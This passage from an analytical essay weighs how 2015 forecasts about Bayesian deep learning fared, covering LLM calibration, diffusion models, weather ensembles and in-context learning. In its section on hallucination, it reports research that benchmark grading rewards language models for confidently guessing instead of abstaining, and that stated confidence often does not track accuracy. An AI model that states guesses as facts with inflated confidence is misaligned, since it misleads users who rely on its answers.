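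Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked for calibration results in the public reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports contain dozens of test results, but none includes calibration. They call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. As they point out, most of the tests already provide a verdict on each answer and some way to obtain the model's confidence in it, which is all a calibration score requires, so the omission is mostly a matter of convention.

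### How training produces probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives a reply y to a prompt x the probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Pretraining looks for the weights that minimise the average of −log p over a huge collection of text. This is the same as maximising the likelihood, the P(D | θ) in Bayes' rule. Weight decay acts like a weak prior, but the search still ends with a point estimate. The result is a predictive distribution without a posterior.

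Training a model to predict the next word tends to produce good calibration without anyone aiming for it. The loss is the same quantity as code length in data compression, so it is lowest when the probabilities are right. If a model gives 90% to a word that follows only 70% of the time, further training lowers that probability.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this argument. It takes all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compares their share of the training data with their share of the model's output. If the two shares differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum. Matching shares at one threshold is a weaker condition than full calibration, and the argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

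### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known measurement of how closely a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the gap was 7.4 points. Post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

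Later work mostly supports this finding. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) says that pretrained models are generally well calibrated and that post-training is a significant cause of worse calibration. It attributes part of the problem to the chat format, because a model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as a user's. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research finding that fine-tuning on example answers, which still maximises likelihood, tends to preserve calibration, while methods that optimise a reward tend to cause overconfidence.

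These results concern different kinds of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between a model's internal probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in another, and for post-trained models stated confidence is sometimes the better guide. It is also the kind that matters to most users, because they see only the text.

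*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested the stated confidence of six frontier models in October 2026 by asking them to identify which answer a teenager had written. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a figure such as "90% sure" mostly reflected which model had produced it. The task is narrow and unusual, and the same models may do better on ordinary factual questions, but a user cannot easily tell which kind of question they have asked.

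### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to pretraining and partly to what happens afterwards.

The part about pretraining starts from an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can be turned into a classifier for this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

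error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is how often the classifier is wrong on an equal mix of true statements and random falsehoods. V and E are the sets of valid and false statements, and δ is the calibration gap from the argument about scaling. A stranger's birthday has 364 wrong dates and no pattern to identify the right one, so the classifier does little better than chance, and the bound on the error rate is close to 1 unless δ is large. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

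The bound implies that a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of human text, because people don't write like that. A pretrained model can give each of 365 dates the correct small probability and then state one of them as a fact.

Post-training could remove such errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate an abstention below an answer with a minor falsehood.

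They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. For a model with 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but at 60% confidence it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

AA-Omniscience already works roughly like this. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. According to Live in the Future, a technology site, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time, but gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the rest. About 38% of its answers were wrong and only about 5% were abstentions, for a net score of roughly 0.19. *Behold Mythos!* describes a similar pattern in Claude Fable 5, which came first on the overall index but 15th on a measure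 of how often a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1 would rank higher on accuracy alone, but its net score is slightly lower, by a difference within the margin of error.

The claim about incentives is simple arithmetic and clearly right, but it is less certain that tests are the main reason language models still make things up. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can be right about every possible question, to which Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can always decline to answer. The other is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which would reward false confidence even if every public test were reformed. Developers also have their own reasons to reduce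 false answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's definition of honesty includes calibration, which partly means not guessing when confidence is low.

### Diffusion models

Most of the well-known image generators of the early 2020s are diffusion models, which learn to reverse the gradual destruction of a picture. Training adds a little random noise to a photograph again and again, often 1,000 times, until only noise remains. One step is

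q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(√(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁, βₜ I)

which means that each pixel of the new picture xₜ comes from a bell curve around a slightly faded version of the old pixel, with variance βₜ. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and undoes the steps one at a time. Many different photographs could lie behind the same noisy picture, so the network has to learn a distribution over slightly cleaner pictures.

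Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in March 2015, two months before Ghahramani's review, which doesn't mention it. They wanted to maximise the likelihood of the training pictures, but that requires integrating over every possible sequence of noisy versions. So they used variational inference, the technique behind many Bayesian neural networks, to derive a lower bound on the likelihood and trained a network to maximise that instead.

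In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel reduced the bound to a very simple training objective in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*:

L = E[‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²]

Here ε is the noise that training has added to the photograph, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, so the network only has to learn to recognise noise. Ho and colleagues took the method from probability theory, but to get this formula they dropped the weights that the theory assigns to the different steps. On small photographs, this improved a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones from 13.5 to 3.2, where lower is better. Keeping the weights still gave better compression.

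DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion brought diffusion models to the public in 2022, and AlphaFold 3 used one in 2024 to predict the positions of atoms in proteins and other molecules. Diffusion models are the best example of an advance that came from probabilistic reasoning. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon separately reached nearly the same method in 2019 by estimating the slope of the data's log probability, so the method would have come from probability theory whichever group had published first. But the network still has a single setting of its weights. The randomness in its output represents the variety of possible pictures and doesn't indicate whether the model has learned the right distribution.

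### Weather forecasts

Weather services were using probabilities long before 2015. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements can grow into large errors within days. Since 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its physical model many times from slightly different starting points. If 15 of 50 runs produce a storm, the chance of a storm is about 30%.

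The first successful neural-network weather forecasts, in 2022 and 2023, gave only one prediction each. The networks were trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. When a storm could take either of two paths, they tended to predict a weak, blurred storm between the two.

Forecasters compare ensembles using the continuous ranked probability score:

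CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and y is the actual value. Lower scores are better, and the score for a single prediction is the size of its error. Suppose tomorrow will be 18 degrees if a front arrives and 22 if it doesn't, with equal chances. A forecaster who predicts the average, 20, is off by 2 degrees either way and scores 2. An ensemble with half its members at 18 and half at 22 scores 2 − 1 = 1 in both cases.

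GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2024, is a diffusion model that generates possible future weather. It can produce one 15-day forecast, in 12-hour steps, in about eight minutes on a single specialised processor. Price and colleagues trained it on data up to 2018 and compared its forecasts for 2019 with those of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, then the leading system. GenCast scored better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead.

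ECMWF put its own machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble. Its developers trained the network directly on a version of the CRPS and fed it random noise to make the ensemble's members differ. ECMWF reported that AIFS ENS outperformed the physics-based ensemble by up to 20% on some measures, including surface temperature, and used about a thousandth of the energy. AIFS ENS has a coarser grid, at about 31 kilometres compared with 9.

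These systems include uncertainty in their forecasts, and grid operators and emergency services can act on it. Google's WeatherNext 2, from November 2025, also combines several separately trained networks, so it includes a deep ensemble. Bayesian machine learning is only partly responsible for this use of uncertainty. Meteorologists had already established that forecasts should be probabilistic and how to score them, and neural networks became useful to them by meeting that standard.

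### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the prompt pairs Paris with France and Tokyo with Japan, and then gives Lima, the model will answer Peru. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, c) × p(c | prompt)

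The sum is over concepts c, such as "the country of this capital" or "the largest country on this continent". Each example shifts weight towards the concepts that fit it. A model trained to predict documents on many subjects would have to learn something like this, because predicting how a document continues requires inferring what it is about. Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in small networks they trained on artificial text with such hidden concepts.

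If the theory is right, one fixed network could behave as though it were weighing several models, which would make the case for the strict reading of "central" stronger than the weights alone suggest. TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from small tables of data, is designed to behave this way. Noah Hollmann and colleagues, who published a version in *Nature* in January 2025, trained it on millions of artificial data sets drawn from an explicit prior. Given a new table, it approximates in one pass the prediction obtained by averaging over the Bayesian posterior. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate in a few seconds than the best conventional methods were after hours of tuning.

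The evidence for general language models is much weaker. A Bayesian's current prediction has to equal the average of the predictions they expect to make after one more observation. For example, someone who initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then sees three heads in four tosses, should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If it lands heads, the probability of heads on the following toss rises to 5/7, and if it lands tails, it falls to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested whether language models had this property and found violations. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with additional data as a Bayesian's would.

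In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues had found another kind of deviation from Bayesian inference. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt. With few training tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian who believed that only those tasks existed. With enough variety in the training tasks, they also solved new tasks, to which that Bayesian would have assigned zero probability. In-context learning therefore resembles Bayesian inference in some controlled settings, but Falck and colleagues' results count against describing language models in general as Bayesian, at least those of 2024.

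### Did the forecasts come true because language models are probabilistic?

A defender of the 2015 forecasts can argue that probabilistic modelling did become central, because the most important AI systems of 2026 are language models, which are probability distributions over text that developers train by maximising likelihood. The defender can add that Ghahramani himself called a neural translation network a probabilistic model.

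The premises are all true, but they show only that the prediction holds on the loose reading, which deserves little credit. On the strict reading, today's language models are still the kind of network that Ghahramani contrasted with his approach. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and says these models lack mechanisms for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. That is a little too strong, since researchers can extract useful signals of uncertainty from a trained model, for example by measuring semantic entropy. But ordinary training doesn't require a model to separate the two kinds.

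Whether the prediction holds in practice depends on what AI systems do when they are unsure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that in a chain of AI agents, confidence is the signal for whether to act, ask the user or stop. Developers often use fixed rules instead. Under OpenAI's confirmation policy, its agents must get the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. As described, the policy depends on the kind of action, not the probability of a mistake. In tests designed to provoke mistakes, it reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

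Other components do use uncertainty. Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous requests. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, knowing this would also block some harmless requests. This probably means the classifier blocks a request at a lower score, much like the clinic that sends every case below 80% to a doctor.

| System | Loose | Practical | Strict | Main reason |
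|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models | Hit | Partial hit | Miss | Some abstention and thresholds, but one setting of the weights |
| Diffusion models for images | Hit | Miss | Miss | Users see samples, and nothing depends on an estimate of doubt |
| Machine-learned weather ensembles | Hit | Hit | Miss | Users act on the probabilities, but no system computes a posterior over weights |
| TabPFN | Hit | Hit | Partial hit | Approximates a Bayesian average with fixed weights |

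The defence works better for Ghahramani's other general forecast, that the coming decade promised substantial advances based on the probabilistic framework. Diffusion models and weather ensembles are substantial advances by ordinary standards, arrived by mid-2025, and make real use of probability theory. The forecast is therefore a hit on the loose and practical readings. It deserves more credit than the forecast of a central role does on the loose reading, because few people in 2015 expected either advance. On the strict reading it is at most a partial hit, for which TabPFN is the best evidence.

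### The verdict on Wang and Yeung

The reasoning models of 2026 are a direct test of Wang and Yeung's claim that logical deduction, causal inference and handling uncertainty call for graphical models. Wang and Yeung also thought the neural network and the graphical model should exchange information within one probabilistic model, because training them separately amounts to assuming that nothing uncertain passes between them.

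For logical deduction, the claim no longer holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Neither company describes a graphical model in these systems. The reasoning happens in a chain of thought that the same network writes one token at a time, so perception and reasoning are not separate components.

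Wang and Yeung expected the missing ability to come from graphical models, but it came from larger neural networks with different training. This counts against their argument for hybrids, even though training a network by reinforcement learning to reason at length goes beyond the "conventional" deep learning they could have known in 2016.

The evidence on causal inference is less direct. Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game by acting in it requires some causal reasoning, but it differs from estimating a drug's effect from hospital records, where statisticians still use explicit causal models. Wang and Yeung used medical diagnosis as their example, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on a test of clinical uses. This is an improvement over earlier models, but the test includes no comparison with a graphical model.

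Wang and Yeung's argument holds up best on uncertainty. A graphical model can calculate the probability of each disease and how a new symptom changes it. Most frontier models reason far better than any system from 2016, but their stated confidence was useless in the October test.

Their comparison of graphical models and deep learning was therefore wrong as a prediction, except partly about handling uncertainty, though it was a reasonable description of 2016. Their explicit forecast that more applications would combine the two approaches and that methods would scale better was correct, but easy to make.

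## Why the forecasts missed

Bayesian methods stayed out of the leading AI systems mainly because averaging over many models takes several times as much computation as using one, and the benefit was usually too small to justify it. Larger data sets, pretraining and substitutes that need less computation all reduced that benefit. Forecasters could not have foreseen this from the theoretical arguments for Bayesian reasoning, which don't account for computation.

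Most accounts of what went wrong come from advocates, whose tone has become less optimistic over the years. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019), Wilson wrote that the field was gaining visibility "because we are making progress". Five years later, Wilson and 24 other researchers described its mainstream adoption as "sluggish" in the position paper *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024). In November 2024, Ghahramani helped to organise a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, on what role Bayesian methods still had. The organisers wrote in their report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* (Fortuin, Khan and colleagues), that the methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact".

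These admissions are credible because they go against the advocates' own interests. The advocates' explanations need more checking, since researchers may prefer to blame an obstacle that further research could remove. They also disagree about what people expected. Fortuin and colleagues think researchers often expected too much of Bayesian methods and then lost faith in them. Sommer and Rügamer, who made the case for sampling in 2026, think people expect too little of it because they remember older, slower versions.

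### A theory of ideal reasoning

Ghahramani's case for probabilistic methods rests partly on arguments about how a rational system should reason. Besides the Dutch book argument, he cites axioms the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox set out conditions for a sensible measure of belief, such as that two valid ways of working out the same belief should give the same answer, and showed that any measure meeting them must follow the rules of probability. Ghahramani presents the probabilistic approach as a "normative theory" for AI, meaning a theory of how a system ought to learn.

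A theory of ideal reasoning supports a forecast only if we also assume that systems closer to the ideal will outperform other systems that cost the same to build and run. Neither Cox's axioms nor the Dutch book argument supports that assumption.

Several speakers at Dagstuhl questioned whether the theory applies to modern AI. Jeremias Knoblauch of University College London listed three assumptions behind traditional Bayesian methods: the model is correctly specified, the prior captures what the modeller believes, and the computation is feasible. All three are hard to meet with large neural networks. Hardly anyone thinks that some setting of a network's weights exactly matches the process that produces human language, and hardly anyone has beliefs about what an individual weight should be. Nobody can compute the exact posterior either. Another speaker, Alexander Alemi, pointed out that Bayesian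 predictions are provably optimal only on average, and only if the model is correctly specified.

The Dutch book argument is also weaker against ordinary networks than it seems. A language model with one set of weights computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This makes its probabilities for different texts consistent, so no set of bets placed on those texts at those probabilities is guaranteed to lose money. The network behaves like a Bayesian model that assigns all its probability to one setting of the weights. Wilson describes ordinary training in much the same way, as a very crude approximation to the posterior.

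The network in the earlier medical scan example, which gave a tumour probability of 0.9 instead of 0.62, was overconfident but consistent. If it bet on its probabilities, it would lose money on average, but no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from any particular set of bets. Extended versions of the argument, which cover bets made before and after new data arrive, require updating by Bayes' rule, but they also don't account for the computation this takes.

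The theory's appeal helps to explain why the forecasters were so confident, but not why other methods overtook theirs, since the same theory supports Bayesian optimisation, where Ghahramani's claim held up well. His view that Bayesian methods were already becoming competitive was a judgement about engineering, not just an ideal, and it turned out to be too optimistic for large networks.

### The growth of data

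More data usually means less uncertainty for a posterior to represent. Suppose a hospital estimates the proportion p of patients who respond to a drug from n cases. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the estimation error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a proportion near one half, the standard error with 100 patients is 0.05, so an estimate of 50% could easily be five percentage points off. With a million patients, the standard error is 0.0005 and the estimate is almost certainly within a fifth of a point, so keeping a whole distribution over the proportion would hardly change any decision.

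Ghahramani's two replies to this objection, described earlier, have held up only partly. Some Bayesian models keep growing as data arrive, but developers got the same result by building larger networks. Many large data sets are collections of small ones, but recommendation systems handle such data with one shared network.

Large networks complicate the argument. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, includes a test on an image network with 25 million weights and 1.2 million training photographs, or about 20 weights per photograph. Wilson argues that the data leave such networks "underspecified". Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions for new inputs, so the posterior stays wide, and averaging should help most when it is wide. On this view, the trend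 towards larger networks should have made Bayesian methods more valuable.

Language models reversed the ratio of weights to data. Chinchilla, the model from the compression experiments, has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 for every weight. The posterior over the weights can stay wide even with plenty of data, so the ratio alone doesn't settle whether uncertainty about the weights matters. That depends on whether plausible settings of the weights still give different answers to anything users ask.

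*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train for one epoch* (Aitchison, 2024) gives a more precise reason why Bayesian methods matter less for language models, which are typically trained for about one epoch, or one pass through the training data. A network that sees the same examples many times can reduce its training loss by giving a probability of 1 to every answer it has seen, which makes it overconfident about new cases. Averaging over a posterior counteracts this overconfidence, so it is less useful when a network sees each example only once.

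Developers of language models, however, often use each piece of text only once, which is also the main reason they gave up dropout. Every batch is then new to the network, so the loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. Bayesian averaging minimises the same loss, but also averages over the uncertainty the data leave about the process that produces the text. Aitchison concludes that we have no good reason to expect Bayesian methods to reduce overfitting or improve calibration in pretraining. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already made a similar point about overfitting, arguing that training for ten epochs is roughly like training once on ten copies of the data, which are only a tenth as varied as the same amount of new text.

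Aitchison co-wrote the position paper that calls Bayesian deep learning necessary, with 24 others, so his criticism comes from within the field. But two methods can aim at the same target without getting equally close to it from the same amount of text, and Sommer and Rügamer mention experiments in which averaging over a posterior improved text prediction. His argument also applies only to text like the training text, whereas Gal mainly wanted networks to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Aitchison expects Bayesian methods to remain essential in science and statistics, where the purpose of the analysis is to measure the uncertainty left by limited data.

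### Pretraining in place of a prior

Bayesian methods were expected to be especially useful for small data sets because the prior adds knowledge from outside the data. For example, if 3 of a doctor's first 10 patients on a drug have a side effect, those patients alone suggest a rate of 30%. If the doctor's earlier knowledge carries as much weight as data on 90 patients, 9 of whom had the side effect, the combined estimate is (9 + 3)/(90 + 10) = 12%.

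Someone has to supply the prior, which is practical in a small model whose parameters have a meaning. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), for example, a Bayesian model relates a fast-food chain's weekly sales to its advertising, and the prior can include the manager's views. But managers have no such views about the individual weights of a neural network. Participants in a panel discussion at Dagstuhl disagreed about whether anyone could construct a prior for a neural network that they actually believed.

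Pretraining avoids this problem. A network that has learned from a large part of the internet needs only a few examples of a new task, and nobody has to write down what it already knows. In the side-effect example, the training text takes the place of the 90 earlier patients.

Papamarkou and colleagues accept that large pretrained models can learn from a few examples, but they argue that Bayesian methods would add a usable measure of uncertainty. The doctor's prior, for example, contains both an estimate, 10%, and a measure of how firmly to hold it, the 90 patients. Ordinary pretraining provides something like the estimate but no explicit measure of its strength. Developers who fine-tune the network on a small data set therefore have to decide, usually by trial and error, how much the new examples should change it.

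Pretraining thus replaced the prior's role in improving predictions, but not its role in representing uncertainty. This may be why several advocates now concentrate on fine-tuning. Aitchison told the Dagstuhl seminar that Bayesian methods are easier to apply in fine-tuning than in pretraining, and described putting a posterior over a small set of added weights, known as a low-rank adapter. In the Llama 3 experiment described earlier, sampling part of the weights made a fine-tuned model better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that Bayesian methods can add something pretraining leaves out.

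### The cost of many models

Antorán Cabiscol's explanation is that Bayesian inference does not scale to large networks and large data sets. It in effect scores every hypothesis by how well it agrees with the data, and a modern network allows far too many hypotheses to score. Ordinary training scales because it needs only one good setting of the weights. In the thesis, Antorán Cabiscol calls attempts to rebuild deep learning on Bayesian foundations "a lost cause" and instead adds uncertainty estimates to networks that others have already trained.

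Averaging over K networks takes about K times the memory and K times the computation, both to train them and to produce each answer. Running the networks in parallel saves time but not hardware, and Papamarkou and colleagues note that even the leading companies are short of processors for training a single large model. They also concede that if uncertainty estimates take more resources than a point estimate, developers might do better to use those resources to make the model more accurate. Averaging five networks therefore has to help more than any other use of the same resources, such as training one much larger network.

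A single bell-shaped distribution around a trained network needs d(d + 1)/2 numbers to describe how the network's d weights vary together. For the image network with 25 million weights, that is about 300 trillion numbers. Storing them would take more than a million gigabytes, compared with about a tenth of a gigabyte for the network itself. Researchers can ignore the relationships between weights and store one extra number per weight, but this loses much of the information about which combinations of weights fit the data.

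In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, Miani writes that Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers" when it has to scale. Distributions that are rich enough to be useful need too much computation, while those that are too simple have "little to no advantage" over an ordinary network. Miani proposes varying the weights only in directions that leave the network's outputs on its training data almost unchanged, so the resulting networks agree about familiar inputs but can disagree about new ones. Miani reports better calibration than several established methods within the same memory limit.

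Heavy computation can't be the whole explanation, because some Bayesian methods need little of it and still haven't become standard. Papamarkou and colleagues call it a misconception that Bayesian networks are inherently slow and use a lot of memory. The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve after training, adds no computation during training and afterward needs only about as much as a few more passes through the data.

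Developers pay for extra computation when it improves results enough. Reasoning models such as GPT-6 Astra use far more computation than models that answer immediately. But Bayesian averaging improved results less than other uses of the same money.

### Substitutes and weak demand

Fortuin and colleagues say researchers often overlooked simpler alternatives to Bayesian methods, such as conformal prediction, adjusting a trained model's confidence, and the bootstrap, which retrains a model on random resamples of its data.

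Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any trained model into lists of answers that include the right one at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a clinic wants a list of possible diagnoses that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 scans with known diagnoses that weren't used to train the network, and scores each as 1 minus the network's probability for the right diagnosis. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For each new scan, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network's probabilities for three diagnoses are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the clinic lists the first two.

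The guarantee needs no prior or posterior, and it holds even if the network is badly calibrated. It does require the new scans to be exchangeable with the 99, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Papamarkou and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer Bayesian methods, which can do without the assumption. A hospital that buys a new scanner loses the guarantee, and a change like that is when it would most want a warning. (A Bayesian network's warning would depend on its model and approximation, so it would have no guarantee either.)

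The substitutes therefore do not seem to have solved the problem. In January 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues asked two chatbots whether "osmium tetroxide" was the correct name for a molecule that is sulphuric acid. Both answered yes, Bing Chat with 100% confidence and Llama 2 with 90%. Those models are now old, but the October 2026 test of stated confidence suggests that the problem remains.

Developers could sell such models because most customers didn't insist on calibrated confidence. In an article published by the software company Neptune (2025), the researchers who wrote the position paper blame the research community for treating predictive accuracy as the only measure that matters. Most developers' reports omit calibration results, which fits this explanation. But more demand for calibrated confidence would not necessarily have led to Bayesian methods, since weather services got the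 probabilities they wanted from networks without a posterior.

### Comparing the explanations

The cases described so far differ in the conditions that these explanations treat as important:

| Case | Data | Cost of Bayesian inference | Demand for uncertainty estimates | Method that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Plentiful | High | Weak | One setting of the weights |
| Weather ensembles | Plentiful | High | Strong | Networks trained to produce varied forecasts |
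| Recommendation systems | Plentiful overall, scarce for each user | High | Mixed | One network shared by all users |
| Laboratory optimisation | Scarce | Low compared with the experiments | Strong | Bayesian optimisation |
| Statistical models in Stan | Often scarce | Low, because the models are small | Strong | Bayesian inference |

Bayesian methods prevailed only where data were scarce and inference took little computation compared with the rest of the work. Demand for uncertainty estimates seems to be necessary but not sufficient, since weather services also wanted them and Bayesian methods did not prevail there. In the recommendation systems, one network could make up for the lack of data about each user, which supports the explanation that shared or pretrained knowledge reduced the need for Bayesian methods.

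Five cases chosen after the fact can't prove much, and these can't separate the effects of data and computation, because the two vary together. A case with a large network and little data would help to separate them. Developers of language models may face this situation if they run out of new text.

It is hard to believe that the forecasts missed because the leading laboratories overlooked Bayesian methods. The Dagstuhl report lists Ghahramani and Kevin Murphy, who wrote the probabilistic textbooks, as working at Google DeepMind, where Ghahramani has been a vice-president of research. Yee Whye Teh, another author of the 2024 position paper, gave DeepMind as one of his two affiliations. Koray Kavukcuoglu co-wrote *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), an influential paper on variational inference, and later became DeepMind's chief technology officer.

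These people knew the methods well, and some had the authority to get them tried. Their positions don't show that anyone tested Bayesian training on a flagship model, and they all worked for one company, Google DeepMind. Still, if the company passed over a large and easy improvement, it did so despite employing people who understood it.

### Early rather than wrong

The most hopeful defence is that the forecasts will come true later than expected, as happened with neural networks. A 1990 forecast that neural networks would dominate AI would have looked wrong in 2005 but right in 2015. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the late 1980s, but other methods were more popular for much of the next two decades. Then larger data sets and faster processors made deep networks the best image classifiers in 2012.

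Advocates see signs of a similar turn for Bayesian neural networks. At Dagstuhl, Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London predicted that these networks would soon not always need more computing resources than ordinary ones. Li has already built some that need less time and memory in theory, but they don't yet run faster on real processors. Sommer and Rügamer go further, saying that sampling is about to overtake methods based on optimisation. Researchers were applying Bayesian inference to neural networks by the early 1990s, but the field's age is not strong evidence against these predictions, because neural networks themselves had to wait about 25 years.

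The comparison has a weakness, though. Neural networks needed a certain amount of data and computing power to become useful, and better hardware eventually provided it. The obstacle for Bayesian averaging is that it needs more computation than a single network, and faster processors speed up both. If computers become a hundred times faster, averaging ten networks will still take ten times as much computation as running one, and developers will still consider other uses for the extra computation.

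This could change if training a larger single network stopped being a good use of money. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines such a case, with text fixed at 200 million tokens and computation unlimited. As a single well-tuned network grew, its loss fell towards a limit. Combining several independently trained networks gave a lower limit. The best combination of methods needed about a fifth as much data as the baseline to reach the same loss. A single network an eighth of the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling. Using that network avoids the ensemble's extra cost for every answer, but not the cost of training the ensemble.

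This is the best evidence that averaging may become more important, because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. But 200 million tokens is less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the largest training sets, and the researchers only predict that the advantage will persist with more data. Bayesians could claim only part of the credit. Wilson regards an ensemble as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, but the researchers gave their networks no prior distribution and computed no posterior. The final product is again a single network with one setting of its weights, so the forecasts would still fail on the strict reading even if every developer adopted the method.

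Sommer and Rügamer also make a narrower claim than the forecasters of the 2010s did. They mainly recommend sampling for networks with up to tens of millions of weights, and for small parts of larger ones. They answer the objection that nobody could store several copies of a model like GPT-5 by saying that any organisation able to train one could afford the storage. That is probably true, but running every copy for every answer would cost much more than storing them. Success on the scale they have in mind would be valuable for medical classifiers and scientific models, but wouldn't make Bayesian methods central to AI as a whole.

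Forecasts with a deadline, such as Cronin's and DARPA's, which ran to 2017, cannot be defended as merely early. That defence is reasonable for forecasts without a deadline only if its supporters name a date or a condition that could prove them wrong. For example, if developers run out of new text and still prefer a single large network to an average of several, it will be much harder to argue that the forecasters were merely early.

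## How other technology forecasts have fared

Advocates of other approaches to AI also made forecasts in 2015, and they too were better at predicting what machines would achieve than which methods would achieve it. Deep learning and reinforcement learning prospered, but several of the designs their advocates recommended did not. Studies of technology forecasts in general report success rates from 14% to 76%, depending largely on how far ahead the forecasters looked and what the researchers counted as success.

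### Deep learning's advocates

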